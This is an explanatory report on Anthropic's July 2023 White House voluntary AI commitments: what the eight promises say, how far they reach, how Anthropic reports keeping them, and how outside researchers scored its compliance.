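# Anthropic and the July 2023 White House Voluntary AI Commitments

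## What Anthropic promised in July 2023

The White House commitments are eight voluntary promises on the safety, security and transparency of artificial intelligence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made them to the Biden administration on July 21, 2023, along with Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Congress had passed no law on the safety of AI models, and the commitments included no monitoring and no penalty for breaking them. Judging whether a company kept its promises therefore requires reading the text closely and looking for evidence.

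### The meeting and its purpose

Biden announced the pledge in six minutes of remarks in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists the executives he referred to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attended with Brad Smith of Microsoft, Kent Walker of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection, Nick Clegg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services. Anthropic had also attended a meeting in May, when Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the heads of four AI companies to press them on the safety of their products.

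The administration wanted voluntary commitments in place while it worked on rules with legal force. The founding document, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said the administration would ask Congress for authority to hold the companies to account, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Zients compared AI with social media, whose harms the government had failed to foresee. The administration also had a diplomatic aim. The fact sheet for the event, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists twenty countries the administration had consulted and presents the pledge as a complement to G7 talks and a coming British summit on AI safety.

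Some of the commitments fit Biden's description of them all as "real" and "concrete" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

### The eight commitments

Each commitment has a headline and a paragraph of detail, and most of what an outsider could check is in the detail.

1. Red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harm or reveal dangerous abilities so that its developer can find the faults before release. The companies promised to do this for every major public release of a new model within scope, and to draw on independent experts. They agreed to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, to cyberattacks, to what a model can do with tools or physical systems, to whether it can copy itself, and to societal risks such as bias. They set no common tests, as WilmerHale pointed out.

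2. Information sharing. The companies promised to set up or join a forum for developing and adopting shared safety standards. Membership is easy to verify. The sharing itself is much softer: the forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and companies will work with governments "as appropriate".

3. Protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever copies the weights has the model. The companies promised to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, to run a program for detecting insider threats as strong as the one guarding their most valuable trade secrets, and to store and handle the weights in a suitably secure environment. This is probably the most concrete of the eight, though outsiders can see very little of it.

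4. Outside reports of flaws. The companies promised bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, including unsafe behavior by a model. Adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty program also counts.

5. Labelling of AI-made content. A company can do this through provenance, a record attached to a file that shows where it came from, or through a watermark, a signal embedded in the content itself. The companies promised one or both for audio and visual material, along with tools for checking whether a given piece came from their systems. Text is exempt. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, wrote text, so the commitment asked little of Anthropic beyond working with others in the industry on a technical framework.

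6. Public reporting. For every significant new model within scope, the companies promised a report on the safety evaluations they ran, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They may hold back findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. The length and detail of the reports are up to them.

7. Research on societal risks. The companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with misuse of a product), advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. These are the vaguest words in the document. There is no budget, headcount or power of veto by which anyone could tell an empowered team from a powerless one.

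8. Help with society's greatest challenges. The companies promised to support research on AI for problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, to support training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology. One modest program under each heading would arguably be enough.

This unevenness makes some commitments harder to judge than others. A company could clearly break the third, fourth or sixth commitment, but it is hard to describe conduct by a working AI company that would clearly break the seventh. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had this problem when scoring the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They found that the text did not specify what would count as satisfactory protection of children.

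They also noticed that only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish information about their conduct. The first requires them to describe their red-teaming, but in the reports that the sixth already requires. A company could run an excellent insider threat program, say nothing about it, and still comply fully. A lack of public evidence is therefore only a weak sign that a company broke a commitment, except the commitment to report.

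### Which models fall within scope

Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The commitments with this limit therefore did not cover Claude 2, which Anthropic had released ten days earlier.

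The first, third, fourth, fifth and sixth promises cover only certain models, and each contains a phrase such as "within scope" or "in scope". The promises to join a forum, do research on societal risks and help with great challenges apply regardless of which models the company sells.

Early readers thought the clause limited the pledge's scope. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the pledge would cover only the next generation of models. Tim Fist concluded in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that the pledge excluded anything no more capable than GPT-4. He thought it probably also excluded narrow systems, which are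 built for one kind of task.

Neither reading settles what happens as the technology advances, because "current" could mean current on July 21, 2023 or current when a model is released. Suppose Anthropic, years later, releases a small, cheap Claude model that beats GPT-4 and everything else on sale in July 2023 but is well behind Anthropic's best model at the time. Under the first meaning, Anthropic has promised to red-team the small model, publish a report on it and secure its weights, while under the second the promises don't cover it.

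The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text for the second round of signatures, added a third possibility. It compares models with the signing company's own most advanced model instead of the industry's frontier, as before. The four cases below are hypothetical, and the answers follow from the wording alone.

| New Claude model | Frontier fixed at July 2023 | Industry frontier moves with each release | Anthropic's own best model at the time (September text) |
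|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, weaker than GPT-4 | Out | Out | Out |
| Small model, stronger than every July 2023 model but weaker than Anthropic's best | In | Out | Out |
| Anthropic's strongest model yet, but behind a rival's | In, if it beats every July 2023 model | Out | In |
| Strongest model from any company | In | In | In |

The third row may be the more troubling one. With a moving industry frontier, a company in second place could keep releasing flagship models without ever having to produce a safety report, which can hardly be what the White House wanted. With a fixed frontier, nearly every new model ends up in scope as the technology improves, including cheap ones that nobody regards as dangerous. The wording gives some support to both readings. "Currently released models" most naturally means models released by the day the document was issued. But the list of models follows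 an "e.g.", which suggests that the White House meant the models as examples of a frontier that everyone expected to move.

It is also unclear whether the September wording applies to Anthropic, which signed in July. The later document contains no statement that the first seven signatories had adopted the change. Wang and colleagues drew on both versions to justify scoring each company on its flagship model, and acknowledged that other models might also be in scope. Their choice is sensible, since a flagship is in scope on most readings, but it does not settle whether the small model is in scope. There is also no agreed measure of "overall more powerful", which is a problem for every reading.

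### How long the pledge lasts

The companies "intend" to stand by the pledge "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". It has no expiry date, and under its terms a change of administration does not end it.

It is less clear what would end the commitments. The clause isn't limited to federal law, so a state or European law might qualify. It is also unclear how much overlap counts as "substantially the same issues", or whether a law on safety reports alone would end the sixth commitment and leave the other seven in force. These questions seemed to have little practical importance in 2023. David Morar and Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute expected American legislation to take a long time, and in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (2023) they urged the companies to go beyond what any foreseeable law would require.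 Whether later laws have met the condition became a practical question only after the change of administration in 2025.

### Anthropic's account of the pledge

OpenAI reprinted the commitments in full in its announcement, *Moving AI governance forward*. Anthropic's most direct statement from that week is Dario Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee four days after the White House event. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) called for requiring new models to pass a battery of safety tests during training and before release. He told the senators that the White House commitments "commit some companies (including Anthropic) to do this type of testing", and that legislation could go further by making the tests mandatory for all models and requiring models to pass them before deployment.

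This account is somewhat generous, since the text contains no schedule of tests during training. But Amodei accurately described the main gap. Anthropic had promised to test its models but not to withhold one that did badly. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post on the blog of the research organization GovAI, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien similarly observed that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release.

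Amodei's testimony also shows that Anthropic was already doing some of what it had just promised. It had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could help someone misuse biology, and it was piloting a process for disclosing risks to other labs. On the day he testified, the company published *Frontier Model Security* (2023), on how developers should protect their model weights. The post doesn't mention the pledge, but it adds detail to the third commitment. It mainly recommends two-party control, under which nobody has permanent access to critical systems and each person must ask a colleague for time-limited access and give a reason. Anthropic said it was still implementing this.

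Anthropic had begun red-teaming its models before Amodei went to the Roosevelt Room. A later finding that it red-teams them would therefore show that it kept that promise, but not that the pledge changed anything.

### Enforcement and first reactions

Most of the early criticism was about accountability. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the White House had given no method for holding the companies to their promises, and it asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules. Morar and Trivedi wanted target dates, independent audits and consequences for failure, and they objected to the small role that advocates and academics had in the plan. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Claims Journal (2023), said that safeguards agreed with companies behind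 closed doors were not enough. Kak wanted a wider public debate, which would raise issues on which companies would almost certainly make no voluntary promises because the results might affect their business models more directly.

The think-tank researchers were more positive. Ee and O'Brien found it notable that the White House had singled out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, more explicitly than in most of its earlier announcements. They also thought the pledge gained some weight when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the announcement. At CNAS, Fist pointed out that the seven signatories included most of the companies able to build a frontier model. Fist still wanted a way for companies to prove compliance, especially on security, where a measure can exist on paper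 without being effective. Paul Scharre, the center's director of studies, called the commitments a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations".

Several lawyers thought the pledge might have more legal force than the word "voluntary" implied. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and the commission (FTC) has treated a company's failure to honor its public promises as a violation. The president had announced this pledge publicly, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a company that broke it could face an FTC case, even though the announcement had no enforcement terms. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* also calls the commitments enforceable by the FTC. According to Furchtgott-Roth and Arner's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*,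 an unnamed FTC official told the Washington Post much the same. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner found the prospect of enforcement astonishing and doubted that the companies had really volunteered.

The theory is plausible for the specific promises. If Anthropic let any employee copy the weights of a model in scope, its promise to restrict access would be false, and a regulator could identify the exact breach. The theory is much weaker for "empowering trust and safety teams", because no particular fact would prove a breach. Uncertainty over scope would also give a company a defense on most of the other promises. The FTC would have to choose to bring a case and then investigate the company's internal practices, because the company never promised to publish most of the evidence.

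## What Anthropic reports about its own progress

Anthropic reports how it keeps its voluntary commitments mainly on a single web page, which it published in November 2024 and has revised several times since. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* that the first version covered 72 commitments from the previous sixteen months. The White House commitments were presumably only some of these, since Anthropic had also taken on a G7 code of conduct, two pledges from a 2024 summit in Seoul, and others on elections, child safety and extremism.

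The page is now part of the Transparency Hub, a section of Anthropic's website that the company announced on February 27, 2025, according to Plushcap, an index of company blog posts. Three versions can be compared, dated November 19, 2024, August 28, 2025 and July 23, 2026. The first date is unreliable because in that version Anthropic (2024) describes its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work, which it launched only in February 2025. Someone must have edited the text without changing the date, so it is uncertain what the page contained when MLex wrote about it. Anthropic now links to archived copies for each half-year since January 2025 but does not list what it changed.

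### How the page works

Anthropic organizes the page by subject, under headings such as risk assessment, cybersecurity and societal impact. Most passages describe company practices and end with a "Related Commitments" line naming the pledges those practices serve. The 2023 White House commitments are not in any of these lines in any of the three versions. In the two earlier versions, they appear only in a list at the bottom of the page, as the fourth of eight items. Searching the page for "White House" is misleading because it leads to a tag for the 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse.

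The omission may mean little, because Anthropic says its pledges overlap considerably, and the G7 code, which it tags on most of the general passages, covers many of the same things. But Anthropic doesn't state which practices it counts toward which of the eight commitments, so readers have to match them themselves.

Anthropic's other disclosure from this period, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), adds only a few details. It is a questionnaire about the G7 code, and most of its answers refer the reader back to the Hub.

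### Testing and information sharing

Anthropic makes many general claims about red-teaming but few about any particular model. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) lists nine techniques that "we may employ", including red-teaming by staff and outsiders, threat modeling with experts, and testing before release. It also names the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR, an independent evaluation group, as outside testers. In the first version Anthropic wrote that it worked with such organizations, and in the later two that it "has worked" with them. Anthropic states all this without documenting it. The only outside check in the passage is a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and it covers the company's procedures, not its test results.

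The page covers most of the dangers that the White House wanted companies to test for, but some have moved from one Anthropic policy to another. In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By July 2026 the RSP's weapons thresholds covered only chemical and biological ones. Radiological and nuclear threats now come under the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, and with other regulations. So Anthropic now describes part of the testing it promised voluntarily in 2023 as legal compliance. The page doesn't mention self-replication, which the pledge singled out, unless "autonomous capabilities" is meant to include it.

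The second commitment, on information sharing, is easier to verify because other organizations are involved. Anthropic helped found the Frontier Model Forum, and said in the G7 questionnaire that it had signed an agreement there to make it easier to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic is a member, but not that it has shared anything, because it doesn't report what it shares.

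The best outside evidence comes from the US government. On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines terms under which the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, do joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. NIST wrote that the evaluations would build on the voluntary commitments, making this one of the few Anthropic actions that a government body has tied directly to the pledge.

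The agreement goes further than the pledge required and has outlasted the administration that negotiated it. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), said in May 2026 that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, and a spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic's was ongoing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that point, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. NIST didn't say how many evaluations involved Claude. Neither announcement mentions any duty to delay a release if the government finds a problem.

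### Security and outside reports of flaws

Anthropic gives the least evidence about protecting model weights, the subject of the third commitment. In all three versions, it says that its models are protected by two-party controls, checks on each user's access and multifactor authentication. In July 2023 it said it was still implementing two-party control, so this is progress if the statement is accurate. But the statement is a single sentence in a passage about security during testing, and it doesn't indicate how many people can access the weights.

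The same commitment requires a program for detecting insider threats. The first version had a section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", but Anthropic described no such program in it. Anthropic cited that section when answering a direct question in the G7 questionnaire about whether it had a program, though it had answered a question about incident reports with a plain "yes". By July 2026 the heading had been shortened to "Cybersecurity Safeguards". Staying silent about this doesn't break the pledge. Readers can check some of Anthropic's general security claims using independent assessors' reports in its online Trust Center, but there is nothing in the Hub for them to check about insider threats.

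Outsiders can test the fourth commitment by trying to report a flaw. In the first version of its report, Anthropic described two private bug bounty programs, one for model safety and one for security, open only to researchers it invited. Both ran on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws to companies for rewards. The programs were still private in August 2025, when Anthropic (2025) next described them. By July 2026 Anthropic had dropped the word "private" from its description, which suggests that anyone can now take part.

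The description of the safety program has narrowed, though, from "model safety issues" to weaknesses in classifiers, the filters that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. The pledge includes incentives for reporting unsafe behavior by the model itself. Users can email Anthropic about such behavior, but the company doesn't mention a reward. It presents the two programs as examples, so it may run others. It gives no figures for reports received or bounties paid.

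### System cards, research and public benefit

Anthropic gives readers the most to check on the sixth commitment, public reporting. It publishes system cards, which describe a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests, and anyone can check whether they cover what the pledge requires. It remains unclear which models get a card. In the first version of its page, Anthropic promised a card or addendum with each new model, but further down it wrote that it published cards only with each new model family. The G7 questionnaire uses the first wording, and the July 2026 version of the page uses the second. The difference matters most for a small model that joins an existing family, which is also where the scope of the pledge is least clear.

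By July 2026 Anthropic was also publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. These explain how its systems might cause harm, what it does to prevent that, and whether it should continue developing and deploying them. The reports go to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees who help choose the board, and outside parties can review them. The White House commitments don't require any of this. System cards and Risk Reports are Anthropic's own accounts of its models, but they are specific enough for an outsider to find mistakes or gaps.

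For the seventh commitment, on societal risks, Anthropic cites research on discrimination, the emotional effects of AI and political even-handedness. It has released its test for political even-handedness so others can run it. On child safety, it describes software that compares uploads with known abuse images. A companion page links to half-yearly reports on this work and on government requests for user data. Evidence that Anthropic has empowered its trust and safety staff is harder to find. Employees can anonymously report violations of the RSP, but Anthropic describes no equivalent channel for the White House commitments.

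In the first version, Anthropic's evidence on privacy included a statement that by default it did not train its models on what users typed or on Claude's replies. In the latest, it says instead that customers can opt out of training, which implies that training is now the default for at least some of them. Anthropic doesn't point out the change. The pledge set no standard for privacy, so the change doesn't break it.

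The eighth commitment, on society's greatest challenges, has the longest list of activities. In 2024 much of it consisted of paying customers, such as Pfizer, which was using Claude to look for cancer treatments. By July 2026 Anthropic had programs of its own:

- a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation on health, education and economic mobility, partly in the form of credits for using Claude
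- an initial $150 million for Claude Corps, which is to train 1,000 fellows and place them with American nonprofits for a year
- a partnership with CodePath, a computer science education provider, that gives more than 20,000 students access to Claude
- Project Glasswing, through which selected organizations use one of its models to find security flaws in their software

The partners could confirm most of this, but the dollar figures are commitments, and Anthropic doesn't report how much it has spent or what the programs have achieved. The list still goes well beyond what the pledge requires.

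### Watermarking

For a long time, Anthropic's position on the fifth commitment, labelling AI-made content, was that Claude produced little that needed a label. In the first version of its description, Anthropic said Claude could take in images but produced only text. By August 2025 Claude could also speak its answers, and Anthropic added this to the description while noting that Claude didn't provide images. In both versions, Anthropic said only that it was working with industry and academia to keep up with watermarking technology, and didn't report marking any content.

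The pledge covers audio but exempts material designed to be readily recognizable as the work of a company's AI system, such as the default voices of AI assistants. Claude's spoken answers closely fit that example. Someone could play a recording elsewhere and pass it off as a person speaking, but the exemption depends on how the company designed the voice. Anthropic could therefore add speech without a watermark and keep its promise.

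Images are less clear-cut. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude did not produce images or video. In July 2026 it wrote that Claude did not generate images or video "of people". Claude can now create PNG and JPEG files. Many of these files are presumably charts and diagrams, which would also be exempt because nobody would mistake them for reality.

In the July 2026 version, Anthropic added that it was preparing to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which began to require machine-readable marks on AI-made content ten days later, on August 2. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic among the signatories of a code of practice for meeting this requirement. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains the company's two methods. Claude adds an imperceptible watermark to its text, which remains when someone copies the text and may survive some editing. Files carry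 a signed record of their origin in an open industry format called C2PA.

Anthropic applies both methods worldwide, not just in Europe. Providers had until December 2 to bring older models into compliance, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic now lists nineteen models with text watermarks, including older ones such as Claude Opus 3. In six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses its words.

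Anyone can check a file with a free online tool. The text detector is open only to approved organizations, such as regulators, news media and independent researchers, and to some business customers. Neither tool is conclusive. Claude marks even text that it has only proofread or translated, and a short or heavily rewritten passage may have no detectable mark.

Anthropic now watermarks text because of a European law, although the White House pledge exempted text. During the previous three years under the pledge, the Hub recorded no labelling.

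### Whether the pledge changed anything

Watermarking is unusual in having such a clear cause. Anthropic doesn't say when or why most of its other practices began, and it was red-teaming its models before it signed the commitments. Even a practice that started after July 2023 could be a response to the G7 code, the Seoul pledges, the RSP, a new law, or customers who want a secure product. The tags don't help identify the cause, since they attribute every practice to some other pledge.

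The agreement with US AISI is probably the best candidate for a real effect of the White House commitments, because NIST linked the two. But NIST also credited Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Amodei had told the Senate a year before the agreement that safety tests should be mandatory. Anthropic might well have let the government test its models without signing the commitments.

Anthropic also chooses what goes on the page. It admits to some unfinished work: in all three versions it is still implementing a tool to detect intimate images shared without consent. It doesn't report breaking any commitment or meeting one late. To show that the pledge made a difference, it would need something like a dated internal record of a test added, or a release held back, because of what it had promised. Former employees might know of such cases. In November 2024, while companies were reporting that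 they were fulfilling the White House commitments, former employees and board members of major AI companies were taking their own warnings to lawmakers, according to Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*

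## How outside researchers scored Anthropic

Anthropic's page doesn't specify which of its practices correspond to which White House commitments. Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, matched practices to commitments themselves for all sixteen signatories. They gave Anthropic 24 points out of 30, or 80.0%. Only OpenAI scored higher, with 83.3%. The mean was 53.3%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%.

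### How the scoring worked

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a phrase from the pledge. The commitment on public reporting had seven indicators, and the one on outside reports of flaws had two. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the phrase described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, which they thought was fairer because each company then controlled its own score. They stopped gathering evidence on December 31, 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which for Anthropic was the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

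Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each mark. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117, about seven per company, by discussion. The final marks are split almost evenly between yes and no, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. That makes 75.6% less impressive than it sounds, though Wang and colleagues call it substantial agreement.

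The team also refined its criteria as disagreements came up during scoring. It published them with a reason for every mark, so readers can check whether it applied the criteria consistently.

### Where Anthropic gained and lost points

The table compares Anthropic's points with OpenAI's and with the average for all sixteen companies, using the marks that Wang and colleagues published.

| Commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Average of all 16 |
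|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Protection of model weights | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 23% |
| Outside reports of flaws | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 34% |
| Labelling of AI-made content | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 35% |

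Anthropic was the only company with full marks for public reporting. The evidence was mostly its Claude 3 model card and the Claude 3.5 addendum, which covered the models' limitations, intended and unintended uses, tests for discrimination, and evaluations of cyber risks and autonomous replication. This is probably the most informative result in the table, because the commitment obliges companies to publish, so public documents are the right evidence for scoring it.

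The marks for information sharing are less informative. Anthropic earned most of them just by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum and a consortium run by US AISI, and the last one for agreeing to give the institute access to new models.

Anthropic lost six points, including the one for restricting access to model weights. The researchers found that its RSP discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically mention access to the weights. That seems a little harsh, because they cited *Frontier Model Security*, the July 2023 post on two-party control, for another point. But a strict scorer could reasonably have wanted more, since Anthropic had not finished putting that control in place when it published the post.

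Anthropic missed two more points for research on societal risks. The researchers found that it wanted to accelerate safety work, but found no evidence that it had given a trust and safety team the resources and authority to act. Only Google and Inflection earned this point. On privacy, the researchers reported finding no relevant evidence. OpenAI earned its privacy point for describing how it limits personal information in training, and the first version of Anthropic's commitments page included a similar statement about training data. The researchers may have missed that statement, or it may not have been there when they looked, since the date of that version is uncertain.

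The other three cover the whole of the eighth commitment:

- On research into problems such as climate change and cancer, the researchers found nothing relevant from Anthropic.
- On education and training, they found courses on using Claude, but none aimed at students, workers or the general public.
- On public understanding, they considered a project in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft a constitution, or set of principles, for an AI system. They decided that it gathered people's views without teaching them about the technology.

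No company earned the point for public understanding. The criterion required a lasting program covering the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of AI, which is a strict reading of a promise to help citizens understand it. The research criterion was also strict. It excluded work done mainly for commercial gain, which would rule out work for a paying customer like Pfizer. It should arguably also have ruled out some of the work that earned other companies the point, such as a partnership between Palantir, a data-analysis company, and an energy firm.

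Even so, zero out of three is a poor result on one of the easier commitments to meet. Anthropic has since started programs with the Gates Foundation and CodePath that would probably earn it at least two of these points.

### How firm the score is

Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic all four labelling points in its total of 24 by default, because it made no audio or visual models. Without those four indicators, Anthropic scores 20 out of 26, or 76.9%. OpenAI earned its labelling points, so its score stays at 83.3% and the gap between the two companies roughly doubles.

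It makes sense not to penalize a company for failing to watermark images it doesn't produce, but leaving the question out would have been better than awarding a point by default. The default point is harder to defend for the fourth indicator, which covers whether the company works with others on a technical framework for labelling, because a company that produces only text can still do that work.

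The headline score counts each indicator equally, so public reporting, where Anthropic did best, has more than twice the weight of the eighth commitment, where it did worst. Weighting all eight commitments equally lowers Anthropic's score to 77%, and also leaving out labelling lowers it to about 74%. These adjustments are small, and Anthropic stays far above the average signatory under all of them.

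Anthropic's most doubtful point is the one for red-teaming coverage. The criterion requires tests in every area the pledge lists, including cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication. The evidence cited for Anthropic is a post about red-teaming for national security, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for trust and safety. That description doesn't include self-replication or tool use. Wang and colleagues denied Amazon the same point because they found no evidence that it tested for either, and denied it to Google because its tests left out tool use.

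Anthropic did test for self-replication. The same researchers cite its evaluations of "autonomous replication" as evidence under public reporting. Such tests usually give a model tools, so Anthropic may well have deserved the point. But the evidence listed for it doesn't meet the criterion, and without the point Anthropic would tie with Google at 23.

Small changes like this matter because the top four companies are each one point apart, with OpenAI on 25, Anthropic on 24, Google on 23 and Microsoft on 22. Google lost a point because it had extended an existing bug bounty program to cover AI instead of setting up a new one, although the pledge allows either. The scorers also treated plans differently, giving Anthropic credit for security measures it "is implementing" but giving Apple none for its intention to label images. The scores support placing Anthropic in the leading group, but they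 don't really support ranking the companies within it.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent, though none of the discrepancies affects Anthropic's marks. Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting model weights as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from how Wang and colleagues scored Palantir. Their detailed table gives it all three points by default, on the grounds that it doesn't develop frontier models, but elsewhere they count it among eleven companies that scored zero. Palantir's overall score is therefore 47% in one place and 36.7% in another. The conference version also gives the overall mean as 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results.

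### What a zero means, and a one

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't mean the company broke its promise, since most of the commitments don't require publication. Wang and colleagues add that companies may have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Anthropic's zero for access to weights is compatible with very tight restrictions that the company didn't disclose.

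A score of one also has limits. Anthropic earned the point for an insider threat program because its RSP mentions one, which is evidence that the program existed but not that it works. (The reference beside that score leads to a different document, *Frontier Model Security*.) Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts on external red-teaming, but Cohere got the same point just for taking part in a public red-teaming challenge. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undercut them. Meta earned its point for protecting children through partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

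A high score does not show that the pledge changed a company's behavior. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies making such pledges publish a report six months later, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

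The researchers praise Anthropic's commitments page as a model for this kind of reporting because it lists the company's pledges and connects them with its actions. They add that the page doesn't establish whether Anthropic met their standard or the White House's. The praise is fair by industry standards. The researchers found other companies making broad claims of compliance with little proof, and they rejected some of those claims, including Meta's argument that publishing information about its models counted as sharing it with other companies and governments. For this pledge, though, the missing tags make Anthropic's page less useful than the praise suggests.

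### Asking the companies

In July 2024, on the first anniversary of the pledge, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. According to Wang and colleagues, six replied, including Anthropic, and Inflection did not. They report that Heikkilä found more evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing, outside reports of flaws and public reporting.

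Wang's team gave Anthropic full marks on those last three commitments. The results don't necessarily conflict. Heikkilä's finding was about the companies as a group, and Anthropic signed its agreement with US AISI about a month after the article. That agreement earned it the point for sharing information with government. Heikkilä also asked outside experts for their views, including Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan. Hindi (2024) reports in *Hickok*, the university's news item on those comments, that Hickok called tech companies "nowhere near" safe and trustworthy AI and wanted regulation to protect people's rights.

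Another anniversary check, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, relied largely on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. The article makes specific complaints about OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google but doesn't mention Anthropic. That omission is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that Anthropic met its commitments.

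One of the complaints could affect Anthropic's ranking. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bug bounty program excluded problems with its models. Wang's team gave OpenAI both bounty points, including one for covering model issues, and cited a 2023 OpenAI document. If Stein-Perlman was right, OpenAI should lose at least one of those points, and Anthropic would tie with OpenAI or rank above it.

Transformer also quoted an OpenAI whistleblower, who had told the Washington Post that the company rushed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week and "basically failed at the process". The researchers gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming in their later scoring. They assessed a different model, o1, but their method would have excluded the whistleblower's account anyway. The same limitation applies to Anthropic, whose full marks for red-teaming also rest on its own descriptions.

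In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories to list specific actions under each numbered promise in the White House commitments and in an accord on AI and elections that companies had signed in Munich. It published the replies in alphabetical order, and Amazon's (Schrantz, 2025) is followed by one from the chip designer Arm, with none from Anthropic between them. The center said it was studying all signatories, so it presumably wrote to Anthropic too. The pledge didn't require companies to answer, and the lack of a reply could have an ordinary explanation, such as an email sent to the wrong inbox.

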